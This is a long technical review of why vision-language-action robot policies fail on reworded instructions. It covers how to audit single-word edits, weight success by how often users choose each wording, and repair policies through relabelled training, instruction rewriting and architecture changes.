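The researchers ran a canonical instruction and a paraphrase of it under identical conditions. During the paraphrase run, just before the last block of the movement network, they replaced Qwen's output for the paraphrase with its output for the canonical instruction and kept the other inputs the same. Success rose from 60% to 96%, and the replacement removed 96.8% of the difference between the predicted movements. When they inserted the output for a different task instead, the predicted movement shifted towards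 that task.

The experiment shows that the fault reaches the movements through Qwen's output, and that the last block works normally when given familiar output. Yin and Zhang also conclude from it that Qwen had kept the paraphrase's meaning, but this doesn't follow because the output they inserted already identified the right task. The robot would have recovered just as well if Qwen's output for the paraphrase had contained nothing useful.

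Another of their experiments is better evidence that the meaning survives. Using eight of the ten tasks, they identified 32 directions in which Qwen's output for paraphrases consistently differs from its output for canonical instructions. They then removed those directions from the output for the other two tasks, and repeated this with different pairs of tasks left out. Successes rose from 11 to 18 in 20 rollouts, though that is a small sample. Removing 32 random directions had almost no effect on the predicted movements. Removing directions can't add information about which task to do, so that information must already have been in the output. This rules out the simplest objection to the replacement experiment.

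When given a paraphrase, a policy sometimes predicts a movement that better matches another task. Yin and Zhang took 100 starting images, ten for each LIBERO-Goal task, and compared the first movement predicted for a paraphrase with those predicted for all ten canonical instructions. The closest match was the right task in 67.5% of cases for VLA-Adapter, 51.6% for SmolVLA and 94.1% for π0.5, compared with 10% for guessing. The mismatches support Kim and colleagues' view that many failures start with the wrong task, although the test used only one paraphrase per task.

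The camera image also contributes to the problem. Qwen processes the instruction together with an image, so its output for the same sentence changes with the scene. When Yin and Zhang gave Qwen a fixed dummy image but let the rest of the policy use the real one, success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 61.6%.

Other VLAs don't have such a clear weak point. Replacing the features at any single layer recovered at most 10.5% of the difference in movements for SmolVLA and 31.3% for π0.5. Finding no effect at one layer of such a policy therefore doesn't show that its language processing is sound.

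### Why OpenVLA's failures seemed to have no pattern

Karnik and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which of ERT's instructions made OpenVLA fail to pick up a Coke can. Kim and colleagues did find a pattern with LIBERO-Para, but they averaged over thousands of instructions, far more than ERT tried on this task, so the two results are compatible.

Object names may cause some of the failures. Karnik and colleagues published two example instructions, one that succeeded and one that failed. Both call the object just "the can", one of the category words that did badly in Watts and Cui's tests. The missing word "Coke" might explain part of OpenVLA's overall drop, but it can't explain why only one of these instructions worked, since it is missing from both. Rerunning the same instructions with "Coke" restored would show how much the name matters.

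Even a clear average pattern is a poor guide to a particular sentence, as the opposite effects of "purple" show. To explain why one instruction failed, the auditor has to test the words in that instruction.

### Testing one edit at a time

Each word change is worth testing in two ways. Making only that change to the canonical instruction shows whether it can cause a failure by itself. Undoing it in the failing instruction shows whether the failure depends on it. Using only one of these tests can miss changes that cause failure only in combination.

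In an invented example, a policy succeeds with "put the bowl on the stove" but usually fails with "set the bowl gently on the burner". The auditor runs each instruction from the same 50 starting states.

| Instruction | What it tests | Success |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the bowl on the stove" | Canonical instruction | 94% |
| "Set the bowl on the stove" | New verb alone | 92% |
| "Put the bowl gently on the stove" | Adverb alone | 90% |
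| "Put the bowl on the burner" | New destination name alone | 40% |
| "Set the bowl gently on the burner" | All three edits | 10% |
| "Put the bowl gently on the burner" | Original verb restored | 12% |
| "Set the bowl on the burner" | Adverb removed | 36% |
| "Set the bowl gently on the stove" | Original destination name restored | 88% |

The word "burner" is the main cause of the failure. Replacing "stove" with it lowers success by 54 points on its own, and restoring "stove" in the failing instruction recovers 78 of the 84 points lost. Adding "gently" to the canonical instruction makes no measurable difference, but removing it from the failing one recovers 26 points, so it matters only when the instruction also says "burner". The verb has no clear effect in either direction.

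The full procedure has six steps:

1. Confirm with fresh rollouts that the instruction fails and the canonical one works.
2. List every difference between them as a separate edit, including object names, verbs, added words, sentence form and capital letters.
3. Write one instruction that makes each edit alone and one that undoes it alone. With k edits, this gives 2k + 2 instructions, including the original two. (With only two edits, some of them are the same.)
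4. Run them all from the same starting states and use McNemar's test to compare each single-edit instruction with the canonical one and each restored instruction with the failing one. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, six in this example, guards against chance findings.
5. Check which object the gripper approached, and whether its path resembles another task's. This separates a robot that misunderstood the name from one that knew where to go but moved badly.
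6. Repeat the important edits with other synonyms and in other tasks. If "hob" and "cooktop" fail too, the policy probably knows the stove by only one name. If they work, the problem may be specific to "burner".

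## Judging whether the instructions resemble what users say

If a robot fails whenever someone calls the stove a "burner", how much the failure matters in practice depends on how many people use that word. The audit can't show how many do, because a language model chose the word.

An auditor can ask three different questions about a sentence: whether a person could say it, whether people would judge it human, and how often users say it. Almost any grammatical sentence is something a person could say. Asking people which sentences sound human removes the strangest ones, but a sentence can sound natural and still be rare. To estimate the failure rate users should expect from a drop in success, the auditor needs to know how often users choose each kind of wording.

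### Asking people which instructions sound human

Srikanth and colleagues ran a study with 40 participants to test whether Q-DIG's instructions sound more human than those from ERT and Rephrase. The study covered five SimplerEnv tasks, such as picking up a Coke can. For each task, participants saw one picture of the starting state and one of the goal. They wrote two instructions, one in their natural wording and one meant to confuse the robot. They then saw three generated instructions in random order, one from each method, ranked them from most to least human-like, and rated each on a seven-point scale.

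The mean ranks were 1.67 for Q-DIG, 2.10 for Rephrase and 2.24 for ERT, where 1 is the best and random ranking would average 2. Q-DIG ranked significantly better than both other methods (p < 0.001). In the ratings, Q-DIG scored significantly higher than ERT, by 1.07 points, but did not differ significantly from Rephrase. The two results are compatible because ranking forces people to choose even between sentences they find almost equally natural.

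Srikanth and colleagues analyzed the rankings with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which assumes independent groups. But each person's three ranks add up to 6, so giving one method a better rank means giving another a worse one. A Friedman test, which is designed for repeated rankings, would have suited the data better, though it would probably have led to the same conclusion.

The small number of sentences is a bigger problem. If all the participants saw the same sentences, they judged only five per method. As with rollouts, collecting more judgements of those five would provide little information about the method's other sentences. Q-DIG writes in eight styles, and people would probably find its casual sentences more human than its technical ones.

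The instructions that Srikanth and colleagues published for pushing a Coke can vary in how much they sound like something a user would say. In this tiny sample, the least believable instruction, "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container", also did worst, failing all ten times on the real arm. Another, which begins "i'm going to need you to go ahead and move", sounds much more like a person and worked 5 times in 10. Two stilted lists of steps worked 8 and 10 times in 10, about as often as the original instruction.

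Srikanth and colleagues report no comparison between the generated instructions and the ones that participants wrote. Including some of the participants' instructions in the ranking would have shown whether Q-DIG's sentences can pass for human-written or only sound better than ERT's. It would have been more useful to run the policy on the participants' instructions and measure its success rate on wordings that people chose themselves.

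A request like "tidy up a bit" may also sound natural without identifying a task. For *Robobench* (2025), a benchmark for models that plan robot tasks, judges therefore gave separate ratings to 50 instructions that only hint at what to do. They rated each from 1 to 5 for naturalness and for whether a listener could infer the task from the sentence and the scene.

### Rare in the training data, ordinary in a kitchen

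An instruction can be out of distribution for a policy and still be ordinary for a person to say. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) measured how narrow the language is in five datasets that developers use to train or test VLAs. They compared these with two robotics collections that put more emphasis on language: ALFRED, which has step-by-step instructions for household tasks, and SCOUT, which records people talking to a robot.

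The measures cover word choice, meaning and grammar. One, the *compression ratio*, is the size of the text divided by its size after compression with the program gzip. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means little variety.

| Dataset | Sentences | Different sentences | Different words | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 | 49 | 118.2 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 | 74 | 158.9 |
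| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 79 | 134.9 |
| Bridge | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1,189 | 64.9 |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 928 | 56.6 |
| ALFRED | 162,000 | 126,005 | 2,627 | 5.9 |
| SCOUT | 23,000 | 8,795 | 1,631 | 4.9 |

The earlier finding that fewer than 2% of instructions in VLA datasets are unique comes from this survey. That percentage mostly reflects how many demonstrations share an instruction. LIBERO has 50 demonstrations per task, so its percentage couldn't exceed 2% even if every task had its own wording. Language Table has more than a thousand times as many different sentences as LIBERO, but its percentage is almost the same.

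RT-1's instructions use 49 distinct words, including "jalapeno" and "redbull" but not "the", "put" or "please". Someone who says "put the can on the counter" uses two words that appear in none of them.

Wanna and colleagues also found that fewer than 1% of commands contain a negation, and that conditionals are similarly rare. People need negations and conditionals to express exceptions and limits, as in "give me the apple that is not rotten". Commands with several steps are common, especially in LIBERO.

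Wanna and colleagues surveyed only text and didn't test any policies, so their results can't show that narrow language causes the failures. The results do show that an auditor can't use the training instructions as a guide to how people talk.

Whether a word is ordinary also depends on the users. Bridge contains "brinjal" and "capsicum", which are everyday words for eggplant and bell pepper in some varieties of English but unfamiliar in others.

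### What people leave out

Generators designed to find failures tend to add steps, adverbs and extra demands to an instruction. People seem to include fewer of these when a task gets longer.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, asked 50 people to watch demonstrations of 15 tasks and write the instruction they would give another person, which produced 750 instructions. To analyse them, they divided each task into events, such as putting one banana in a bowl. Each event has an action, an object and a destination. They then calculated three ratios:

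- *Coverage* is the share of these actions, objects and destinations that the instruction expresses in some form.
- *Groundedness* is the share that it states directly, so that the listener doesn't have to work them out from the scene.
- *Decomposition* is the number of separate manipulations in the instruction divided by the number that the task requires.

| | One event | Three or more events |
|---|---|---|
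| Words | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Coverage | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Groundedness | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Decomposition | 1.00 | 0.21 |

People stated nearly everything for single events, but for longer tasks they mentioned only about one in five of the required manipulations. For example, someone might say "I want the objects sorted by color" instead of naming each object and its bin.

Xu and Wu then tested how these shortcuts affect π0.5's success rate, using instructions of each form that a language model wrote for 120 simulated tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 38.0% of rollouts when the instructions stated every action, object and destination. The table shows how far that rate falls when the instructions change in one way but still have a separate clause for each manipulation.

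| Change | Example | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Things identified through the scene | "The bin on the right" | 2.8 |
| Result instead of action | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 4.5 |
| Reference left out | "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" | 11.1 |
| Only a wish or purpose | "I want to clear the table" | 15.2 |

On tasks that allowed manipulations to be combined, grouping several objects under one verb also lowered the policy's success rate by 7.6 points, and describing them as a set ("all the yellow objects") lowered it by 10.4. With everything spelled out, the policy succeeded on only about 23.5% of attempts at those tasks, so the set descriptions eliminated over 40% of its successes.

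Some of the 15.2 points may come from invalid instructions. In one of Xu and Wu's examples, "I want to clear the table" replaces an instruction to put a banana in a bowl. A robot that put the banana somewhere else off the table would have done what the user wanted but still failed the check that the banana is in the bowl.

### What people say to a robot

Xu and Wu's participants were writing to another person, and people may talk differently to a machine. *SCOUT* (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024) presents speech addressed to robots, collected in a *Wizard-of-Oz* study, in which hidden people do work that participants think the machine is doing. The 93 participants directed a robot through unfamiliar rooms, with no restrictions on how they spoke. In most of the experiments, one experimenter interpreted the commands and another drove the robot.

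The participants' utterances averaged only 4.61 words, partly because transcribers split combined commands, so "go to the map and take a picture" counts as two utterances. People also had less need to say everything at once. In one exchange, a participant sent the robot "through the doorway", was told there was more than one and asked about the one on the left, and answered "the doorway to your left". That answer has no verb, so a policy that received it as a new instruction, without the earlier turns, would have to guess the task.

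Spoken commands are another source of strange wording. Speech recognition software turned "turn right 45 degrees" into "turn right for you to grieve". No user would say that, but a robot with a microphone may have to handle it. For such a robot, the auditor should collect the transcripts the policy will receive as well as the words people speak.

People also adjust to the listener. In the last of the four experiments, software replaced the person who interpreted the commands. Participants then used 320 different words over 30 dialogues, compared with 661 to 738 in sets of the same size with a human interpreter. Their utterances shrank to an average of 3.32 words. Lukin and colleagues suspect that people used simpler terms because the system kept misunderstanding them. Earlier analyses of the dialogues found that people gave longer and more compound instructions as their trust grew. People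 also came to refer more to landmarks ("the door in front of you") and less to distances.

Other collections differ in what they asked of people:

- In *Balancing Shared Autonomy with Human-Robot Communication* (2018), untrained participants mostly gave a robot arm goals, such as "Place all cups in the tray". One began by naming every cup in turn but switched to vaguer wording out of boredom.
- For *REVERIE* (2019), more than 1,000 crowd workers wrote commands for a future home robot, such as "Go to my bedroom and bring me a pillow". They could use any style, but the researchers gave them extra details to help them avoid ambiguity, so the collection probably understates how vague people are.
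- In GRASP Lab's *Evaluating π₀ in the Wild*, roboticists improvised tasks in a kitchen for over 300 trials. The policy never succeeded with "Close the toilet" (a toy one) and always succeeded with "Close the white lid of the toilet".

GRASP Lab recommends instructions made of a verb and an object. "Close the toilet" has that form and is probably what most people would say, but the policy needed more detail. GRASP Lab doesn't say how many times it tried each wording, so the 0% and 100% success rates may come from only a few attempts.

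An auditor should count polite requests separately, because Kim and colleagues found that phrasings such as "Could you turn on the stove?" lowered success even though a person would hardly notice the difference. SCOUT's transcripts are public, so an auditor could count how often its participants said "please" or "could you". Those participants were directing an exploring robot, however, and people might speak differently to a household robot.

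### Whether to test wordings that few people use

Karnik and colleagues hold that a robot should carry out any instruction that describes a task it can do. Users can't know in advance which wordings will fail, so on this view any valid wording is a fair test, however rare.

Rare wordings also matter because there are many of them. In SCOUT, each distinct sentence occurs about two and a half times on average. A few short commands probably account for many of the repeats, so a large number of sentences occur only once or twice. A policy that handled only the common sentences would fail often, even though each sentence it failed on was rare.

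A wording that is rare overall may be one person's habit. If one user in ten always says "burner", a robot that can't handle that word will fail that user nearly every time, and the average success rate over all users won't show this.

The case against treating these wordings as typical is just as strong. Karnik and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks don't reflect real-world performance. They may be right, but 3D-Diffuser's 53% on ERT's CALVIN instructions doesn't reflect it either. A robot with that score could fail its users every day or almost never, depending on how often they use such wordings.

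Users will usually try another wording if their first one fails, and over time they learn what works, as GRASP Lab's researchers did. This weakens the argument that users can't know which wordings will fail, although the argument still applies to new users and first attempts. Trying again doesn't help if the robot has already knocked a glass off the table. It also leaves users to find a wording that works, and SCOUT's shrinking vocabulary suggests that people who adapt may ask for things in fewer ways.

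Searching for rare wordings is therefore a good way to find faults, and a single confirmed failure can be worth fixing.

### Weighting success by frequency of use

To estimate everyday reliability, the auditor has to collect commands from people and combine the results according to how often each type occurs:

1. Show people the starting scene and the goal, without the canonical instruction or any examples. Pictures work better than a written description, which people would copy. Ask them to address the robot, by voice if that is how they will use it.
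2. Recruit people who resemble the future users, and ask many people for a few commands each. *RoboPlayground* (2026), a system that lets users write their own robot tests, found that the variety of tasks grew with the variety of contributors rather than with the number of tasks alone. The same is likely to be true of wordings.
3. Have two people sort the commands independently into types that may affect success, such as familiar object names, unfamiliar names and hints. Requests that don't identify the task need their own type and their own success check.
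4. Run the policy on a random sample of the collected commands from each type.
5. Multiply each type's success rate by its share of use, and add up the results.

Existing records of commands can supplement the collection if the people who gave them resemble the users. In *RoboArena* (2025), for example, evaluators at many sites choose their own scenes and tasks to compare policies on real robots. But they are testing robots, which may affect what they ask for.

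The random sample in step 4 matters because a search selects the hardest examples of each type. If 10% of users' commands contain an adverb, giving a 10% weight to the success rate on ERT's worst adverb instructions would be wrong, because most of the adverbs people use may not lower the success rate.

In symbols, if type k makes up a share wₖ of commands and has success rate Sₖ, the expected success rate is

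S = Σ wₖ · Sₖ, where the shares wₖ add up to 1.

The rates in this example are invented.

| Type of command | Share of use | Success | Contribution to success | Contribution to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command with the usual object name | 70% | 92% | 64.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Command with another name for the object | 20% | 60% | 12.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Hint, such as "the stove is still off" | 10% | 20% | 2.0 points | 8.0 points |
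| **Total** | 100% | | **78.4%** | **21.6%** |

The robot should succeed about 78% of the time for these users. Weighting all types of instruction equally would give an average of 57%, which would greatly understate its reliability for them. Reporting only the 92% for plain commands would hide most of the failures. Hints make up a tenth of use but cause more than a third of the failures.

The estimate depends on how accurate the shares of each command type are. Suppose the auditor collected 300 commands, each from a different person. If the three success rates were exact, uncertainty in the shares would give the 78% estimate a margin of error of about ±3 points. If the 300 commands instead came from 30 people who each used only one type, the margin would be about ±8 points. Uncertainty in the success rates would widen both margins.

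Even if a type of wording never appears in a sample of user commands, the sample can limit how common it is likely to be. If none of 300 independent commands contains wording like "meticulously exert force", such wording probably makes up less than 1% of commands (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/300). At that share, even if the policy always failed on such wording, its expected success rate would drop by less than one percentage point.

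How often each kind of paraphrase occurs can change the interpretation of published results. π0.5 scored about 71% on LIBERO-Para, where just over half of the paraphrases replace the object's name. If users replaced the name only a tenth of the time, and success rates stayed at 88.5% with the name kept and 56.0% with it replaced, the score would be about 85% (0.9 × 88.5 + 0.1 × 56.0). Asking a few hundred people what they call the objects in LIBERO's kitchen would show which score is closer to what users would get.

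## Repairing the policy and testing it again

Suppose an audit finds that a robot reliably puts a bowl on the stove but fails when the user calls the stove a "burner". Developers can add "burner" to the training data, replace it with "stove" before the instruction reaches the policy, or redesign the network so that both words produce the same internal signal. All three repairs have raised success on reworded instructions. But a repair can lower success on the original wording, and tests can overstate its benefit if their wordings are too similar to those used in training.

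### Training on relabelled demonstrations

The most common repair is to attach new instructions to some of the existing demonstrations and train the policy again. Srikanth and colleagues did this with 50 demonstrations for each LIBERO-Goal task. They divided them among the original wording and eight generated ones, so each wording had five or six demonstrations.

Rephrase, ERT and Q-DIG each generated ten instructions per task. Srikanth and colleagues randomly chose eight from each set for training and kept the other two for testing. They trained a separate copy of each policy on each generator's training instructions, then ran every test instruction 50 times. The table gives success rates in per cent. The average covers seven test instructions per task, one canonical and two from each generator.

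| Policy | Training wordings | Canonical | Rephrase test | ERT test | Q-DIG test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Original only | 97.4 | 90.3 | 66.2 | 63.9 | 76.9 |
| | With Rephrase | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 55.8 |
| | With ERT | 94.6 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 76.4 | 87.3 |
| | With Q-DIG | 93.8 | 84.7 | 66.9 | 88.9 | 82.1 |
| π0.5 | Original only | 96.8 | 90.7 | 62.3 | 67.5 | 76.8 |
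| | With Rephrase | 96.8 | 96.0 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 82.6 |
| | With ERT | 96.4 | 95.9 | 69.6 | 74.8 | 82.4 |
| | With Q-DIG | 96.4 | 95.7 | 70.8 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | Original only | 77.0 | 28.2 | 18.1 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| | With Rephrase | 51.6 | 44.4 | 36.1 | 42.4 | 42.5 |
| | With ERT | 46.6 | 30.1 | 41.9 | 33.6 | 36.8 |
| | With Q-DIG | 64.8 | 47.7 | 37.6 | 55.1 | 49.4 |

The average rose in eight of the nine cases, but a different generator did best for each policy. OpenVLA-OFT improved most with ERT's instructions and GR00T with Q-DIG's, while π0.5 improved by 5.5 to 5.8 points whichever generator was used. Despite GR00T's higher averages, all three of its retrained versions did worse on the canonical instruction, by 12 to 30 points, so a user who already knew that wording would be worse off after the repair.

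The exception is OpenVLA-OFT, whose average fell to 55.8% after training on Rephrase's instructions. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that because Rephrase writes without seeing the scene, its variations miss the policy's real weaknesses, and the policy overfits to irrelevant quirks of the text. This explanation doesn't fit the other results well. Rephrase's instructions did no such harm to π0.5, and in SimplerEnv they helped OpenVLA-OFT the most, raising its success on unseen generated instructions from 37.0% to 60.5%. ERT's instructions raised it to 54.3% and Q-DIG's to 52.2%.

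The failed version also did badly on the canonical instruction, which was still in its training data. A faulty training run would be a simpler explanation for this than the wordings. Repeating the run with two or three other random seeds would show which explanation is right.

Q-DIG has the highest average success rate in SimplerEnv if the task of opening the top drawer is left out, with 63.6% against 61.5% for Rephrase and 57.2% for ERT. Srikanth and colleagues leave it out because the original policy confuses it with similar tasks, and they conclude that Q-DIG works best when a policy is already competent. But if the five tasks count equally, the averages with and without the drawer task imply success rates on it of about 57% for Rephrase, 43% for ERT and 7% for Q-DIG. The average over all five tasks is fairer, because the other two generators had largely repaired the drawer task.

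### Separating new wordings from extra training

Retraining a policy on new wordings also gives it more training, which might help by itself. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. They started with OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, where its success rate was 38.0 percentage points lower with a paraphrase than with the training instruction. They trained two copies further on the same demonstrations, one with paraphrased instructions and a control with the original instructions. Both used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

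The control copy still scored 32.0 points lower with a paraphrase than with the original instruction, while the copy trained on the new wordings scored 2.0 points higher. The new wordings therefore account for nearly all of the repair, which took about an hour of training. The result held for a second random seed, for phrasings that Li and colleagues kept out of the training set, and for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal.

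A policy could also become robust to paraphrases by ignoring the instruction, so Li and colleagues ran a wrong-task control. OpenVLA depended on the instruction for nearly all of its success before the repair, and just as much afterwards.

The main limit of this experiment is that its paraphrases keep the original object names. Kim and colleagues' results on LIBERO-Para suggest that new object names cause most of the drop in performance, so a policy that passes Li and colleagues' test could still fail when an instruction uses a new name such as "burner".

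One of the researchers read 240 of the test paraphrases and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task, although a language model had approved all 240. Without those 78, the measured drops in performance from paraphrasing stayed within their original confidence intervals. But training on such instructions teaches the policy to do one task when it is told to do another.

Developers should therefore remove invalid instructions from the training data too. For example, one instruction in *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) is "To relocate the item, the robot must execute a grasp and place action". It doesn't say which item to move or where to put it, so a policy trained on it has to infer the task from the scene. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) describes a more careful procedure, in which a vision-language model receives the original instruction and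 the first camera frame. The model can then describe an object by its position or appearance instead of only swapping in synonyms.

Relabelling doesn't always work as well as it did for OpenVLA. *CoBoVLA* reports that training SmolVLA, a small VLA, on paraphrases raised its success on a sample of LIBERO-Para from 8% to 36.5%, but lowered its success on the canonical instructions from 83% to 67%. Watts and Cui estimate that such training improved their π0 model's success on natural requests by a relative 20%, but the training didn't remove the large single-word effects described earlier.

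### Rewriting the request before the robot moves

Developers can also leave the policy alone and translate the user's words into wording that it handles well. Watts and Cui do this with a short list of written rules, which they produce in two steps and then apply to each request:

1. They collect many wordings of a set of tasks and score each one. If a simulator can run the task, the score is the success rate over 36 rollouts. Otherwise it is a rougher measure, the difference between the gripper movement that the policy predicts and the one in expert recordings.
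2. A language model, Claude, reads the scored wordings and writes ten to twenty rules. One rule says to keep "plate" and never change it to "dish". Another changes "onto" to "on".
3. When a user gives an instruction, one model analyses it together with a picture of the scene, and a second model rewrites it according to the rules. This happens once, before the robot moves, and takes between about 4 and 20 seconds.

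Watts and Cui tested the rules on 12 SimplerEnv tasks that they had kept out of the first two steps. Some of the test instructions came from acquaintances of the researchers, who watched videos of the tasks and wrote how they would ask a child, an adult and a robot to do each one. Their 37 survey responses gave 363 different phrases. Without rewriting, π0 succeeded on 23.0% of attempts with these phrases. When Claude rewrote them using the rules, the success rate rose by about 5 percentage points, a relative gain of 21.7%. Relative gains ranged from 16% to 27% across three rewriting models and the convoluted, human-written and model-written requests.

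Some of this gain doesn't depend on the rules. The full set improved success on human phrases by 21.7%, but by only 11.2% compared with a rewriter that had one generic rule. For model-written natural requests, the difference between the two rewriters was only 4.7% and may be due to chance (p = 0.09). Even with the full set, π0 still failed on more than 70% of attempts with the human phrases, so rewriting didn't fix most of its failures.

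For π0.5 on LIBERO, the rules raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks from its fine-tuning data, which removed about two thirds of the failures. They made no difference on other tasks. Most of the gain may come from one rule that changes "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" to "stove", which raised success by 45 points on about nine of the 200 test phrases. If all nine are among the 100 phrases for fine-tuned tasks, this rule accounts for about 4 of the 4.2 points. Such a rule also applies to new tasks that involve a stove, but it can't help with an object that never appeared in the scored wordings.

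Rewriting can also hurt instructions that already work. The rewriter with one generic rule lowered π0's success on canonical instructions from 36.1% to 30.5%. The size of this loss is uncertain because there were only 12 canonical instructions, but a deployed system should probably leave wordings known to be reliable unchanged.

### Why voting over several wordings recovers little

If one paraphrase confuses the policy, combining the actions it predicts for several paraphrases might help. Language models often answer more accurately when a program samples several answers and picks the most common. Li and colleagues tried the equivalent for robots. At every step, they gave OpenVLA three paraphrases of the instruction and carried out the predicted action closest to the other two.

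Success rose from 47.6% with one paraphrase to 53.2%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. It was 57.6% with the paraphrase the policy was most confident about, and 85.6% with the training instruction.

Li and colleagues explain this by splitting the error into two parts. Suppose wording k shifts the predicted action by a systematic amount bₖ and also adds an independent random error with variance σ². If the robot carried out the average of K predictions, the expected squared error would be

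‖(1/K) · Σ bₖ‖² + σ²/K.

Using more wordings shrinks the second term, but the first shrinks only if the shifts point in different directions and cancel out. Carrying out the most central action instead of averaging has the same problem. If the policy has learned only one name for the stove, "burner", "hob" and "cooktop" may all lead it to the wrong action, and a vote among them can't supply the name it learned.

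### Deciding when to leave the request alone

Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, address the risk that a new wording does harm. They train a vision-language model to give an unchanged VLA new instructions throughout the task, based on the current scene. In one trial, a person took a green cube out of the bin where the robot had put it. With the original instruction, the VLA then put the cube in the wrong bin. With the trained model's instruction to put the block in the blue bin, the robot recovered.

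The rewriting model first learns from descriptions of successful robot videos. Another language model then writes 16 variations of its instructions for each situation, the robot tries them, and the rewriting model trains on those that worked best. A predictor uses the first camera image to estimate how much the new instruction will improve success over the original. If the estimate is too low, the robot follows the user's original instruction.

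To decide which estimates are too low, Jeong and colleagues collect cases in which the new instructions did harm. They set the threshold so that the predictor's estimates exceed it in only a chosen share α of these cases. The probability of stepping in when this would do harm is then at most α. This technique, *conformal prediction*, guarantees this limit only if the new situations are like the ones used to set the threshold.

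With α at 10%, the system stepped in on 9.3% of the harmful cases in simulation, compared with 38.9% when it acted on any estimate of zero or more. On a real arm, the share fell from 61.1% to 2.2%. The effect on overall success in simulation was smaller:

| When the system changes the instruction | Success |
|---|---|
| Always | 70.9% |
| When the predictor expects no harm | 75.0% |
| When the estimate exceeds the calibrated threshold | 76.0% |

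Changing the instruction throughout the task also worked better than rewriting it once at the start (75.0% compared with 71.3%). Many of the test conditions also move the camera or add objects to the scene, so these figures reflect more than robustness to rewording.

### Separating the words from the movement

The third repair changes the network. Because the camera image affects how VLA-Adapter encodes a sentence, Yin and Zhang designed Grounded Semantic Re-binding (GSR), in which T5, a text encoder with fixed weights, encodes the instruction before it is combined with the image. VLA-Adapter's original language part always receives the sentence "perform the task", so it can no longer pass on differences in wording. The network that produces movements then learns from scratch to use T5's output, with only the canonical instructions as training text.

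*CoBoVLA* describes a stricter separation in three stages. A small text encoder turns the instruction into six codes, each from a list of 32. A planner uses the codes and the camera images to choose a sequence of movement types, and a third network turns these into motor commands. If two wordings produce the same codes, the later stages cannot distinguish them. The text encoder was trained on 27,222 paraphrases that Claude wrote for 231 instructions, without new demonstrations.

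The table gives success rates in per cent and drops in percentage points. ParaVLA is a new policy from Yin and Zhang that keeps language and vision separate until the final network.

| Policy | Training wordings | Canonical | LIBERO-Para | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Canonical | 98.2 | 46.8 | 51.4 |
| VLA-Adapter with GSR | Canonical | 98.0 | 70.9 | 27.1 |
| SmolVLA | Canonical | 72.0 | 4.5 | 67.5 |
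| SmolVLA with GSR | Canonical | 78.0 | 49.1 | 28.9 |
| π0.5 | Canonical | 93.0 | 73.6 | 19.4 |
| π0.5 with GSR | Canonical | 91.0 | 75.6 | 15.4 |
| π0.5 with GSR, trained twice as long | Canonical | 96.0 | 75.8 | 20.2 |
| ParaVLA | Canonical | 92.0 | 72.5 | 19.5 |
| CoBoVLA | Paraphrases | 91.4 | 81.1 | 10.3 |

GSR greatly improved the two smaller policies. For VLA-Adapter, the important step was to stop giving the instruction to the original language component. When Yin and Zhang added T5 but still gave the instruction to that component, LIBERO-Para success rose only to 47.3%.

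GSR had very little effect on π0.5. This version also kept its original instruction, and success was still 74.0% when T5 was given the instruction for a different task, so the policy was mostly not using the new route. Its drop appeared to improve by 4 points, but half of that came from a lower canonical score. With twice as much training, π0.5 did better on both kinds of instruction, but its drop was larger than before the repair, which is a good reason to report both success rates.

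Yin and Zhang also tried GSR on a real robot, using six tasks that share one arrangement of objects. VLA-Adapter alone made the same movement for every instruction and never succeeded. With GSR, it succeeded on 50% of attempts with canonical instructions and 40% with paraphrases.

CoBoVLA has the highest score in the table, but its developers ran each of the 4,092 paraphrases once, while Kim and colleagues averaged five runs for each. Over so many rollouts, chance would move the score by only about a point. A more important difference is that CoBoVLA trained on paraphrases and the other policies in the table didn't. Its developers' comparison with SmolVLA is fairer because both policies trained on the same paraphrases. On the same 200 rollouts, CoBoVLA succeeded in 78.5% and SmolVLA in 36.5%, so CoBoVLA's design seems to improve performance beyond what the extra data provides.

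A much simpler system might do as well on this benchmark. LIBERO-Para has only ten underlying tasks, so a program could match each paraphrase to the nearest canonical instruction and pass that to a strong existing policy. CoBoVLA's developers mention this option but haven't tested it. CoBoVLA's text encoder produced the right codes for 84.5% of the paraphrases. A matching program with the same accuracy, paired with a policy that succeeds on 98% of canonical instructions, would score about 83% even if every wrong match led to failure. A robot with an open-ended list of tasks couldn't use this shortcut. CoBoVLA goes a little beyond the ten tasks. It completed both parts of a two-step command in 78 of 160 attempts without any two-step demonstrations.

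### Testing with wordings the repair has not seen

A repaired policy needs to be tested on instructions it wasn't trained on, preferably from a different generator, because instructions from the same generator may be worded in similar ways. In Srikanth and colleagues' tests of OpenVLA-OFT, training on Q-DIG's instructions and training on ERT's brought almost the same gain on unseen instructions from the same generator, 25.0 and 24.9 points. But the policy trained on Q-DIG's instructions gained only 0.7 points on ERT's and lost 5.6 on Rephrase's, while the one trained on ERT's gained 12.5 points on Q-DIG's.

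Srikanth and colleagues also divided Q-DIG's ten instructions per task into five pairs and held out a different pair for testing each time. Success on the held-out pairs averaged 87.1% and varied little between them. The gain therefore didn't depend on which pair was held out, but all the test instructions still came from Q-DIG. The comparison between the three generators isn't fully independent either, because GPT-4o wrote the instructions for all of them.

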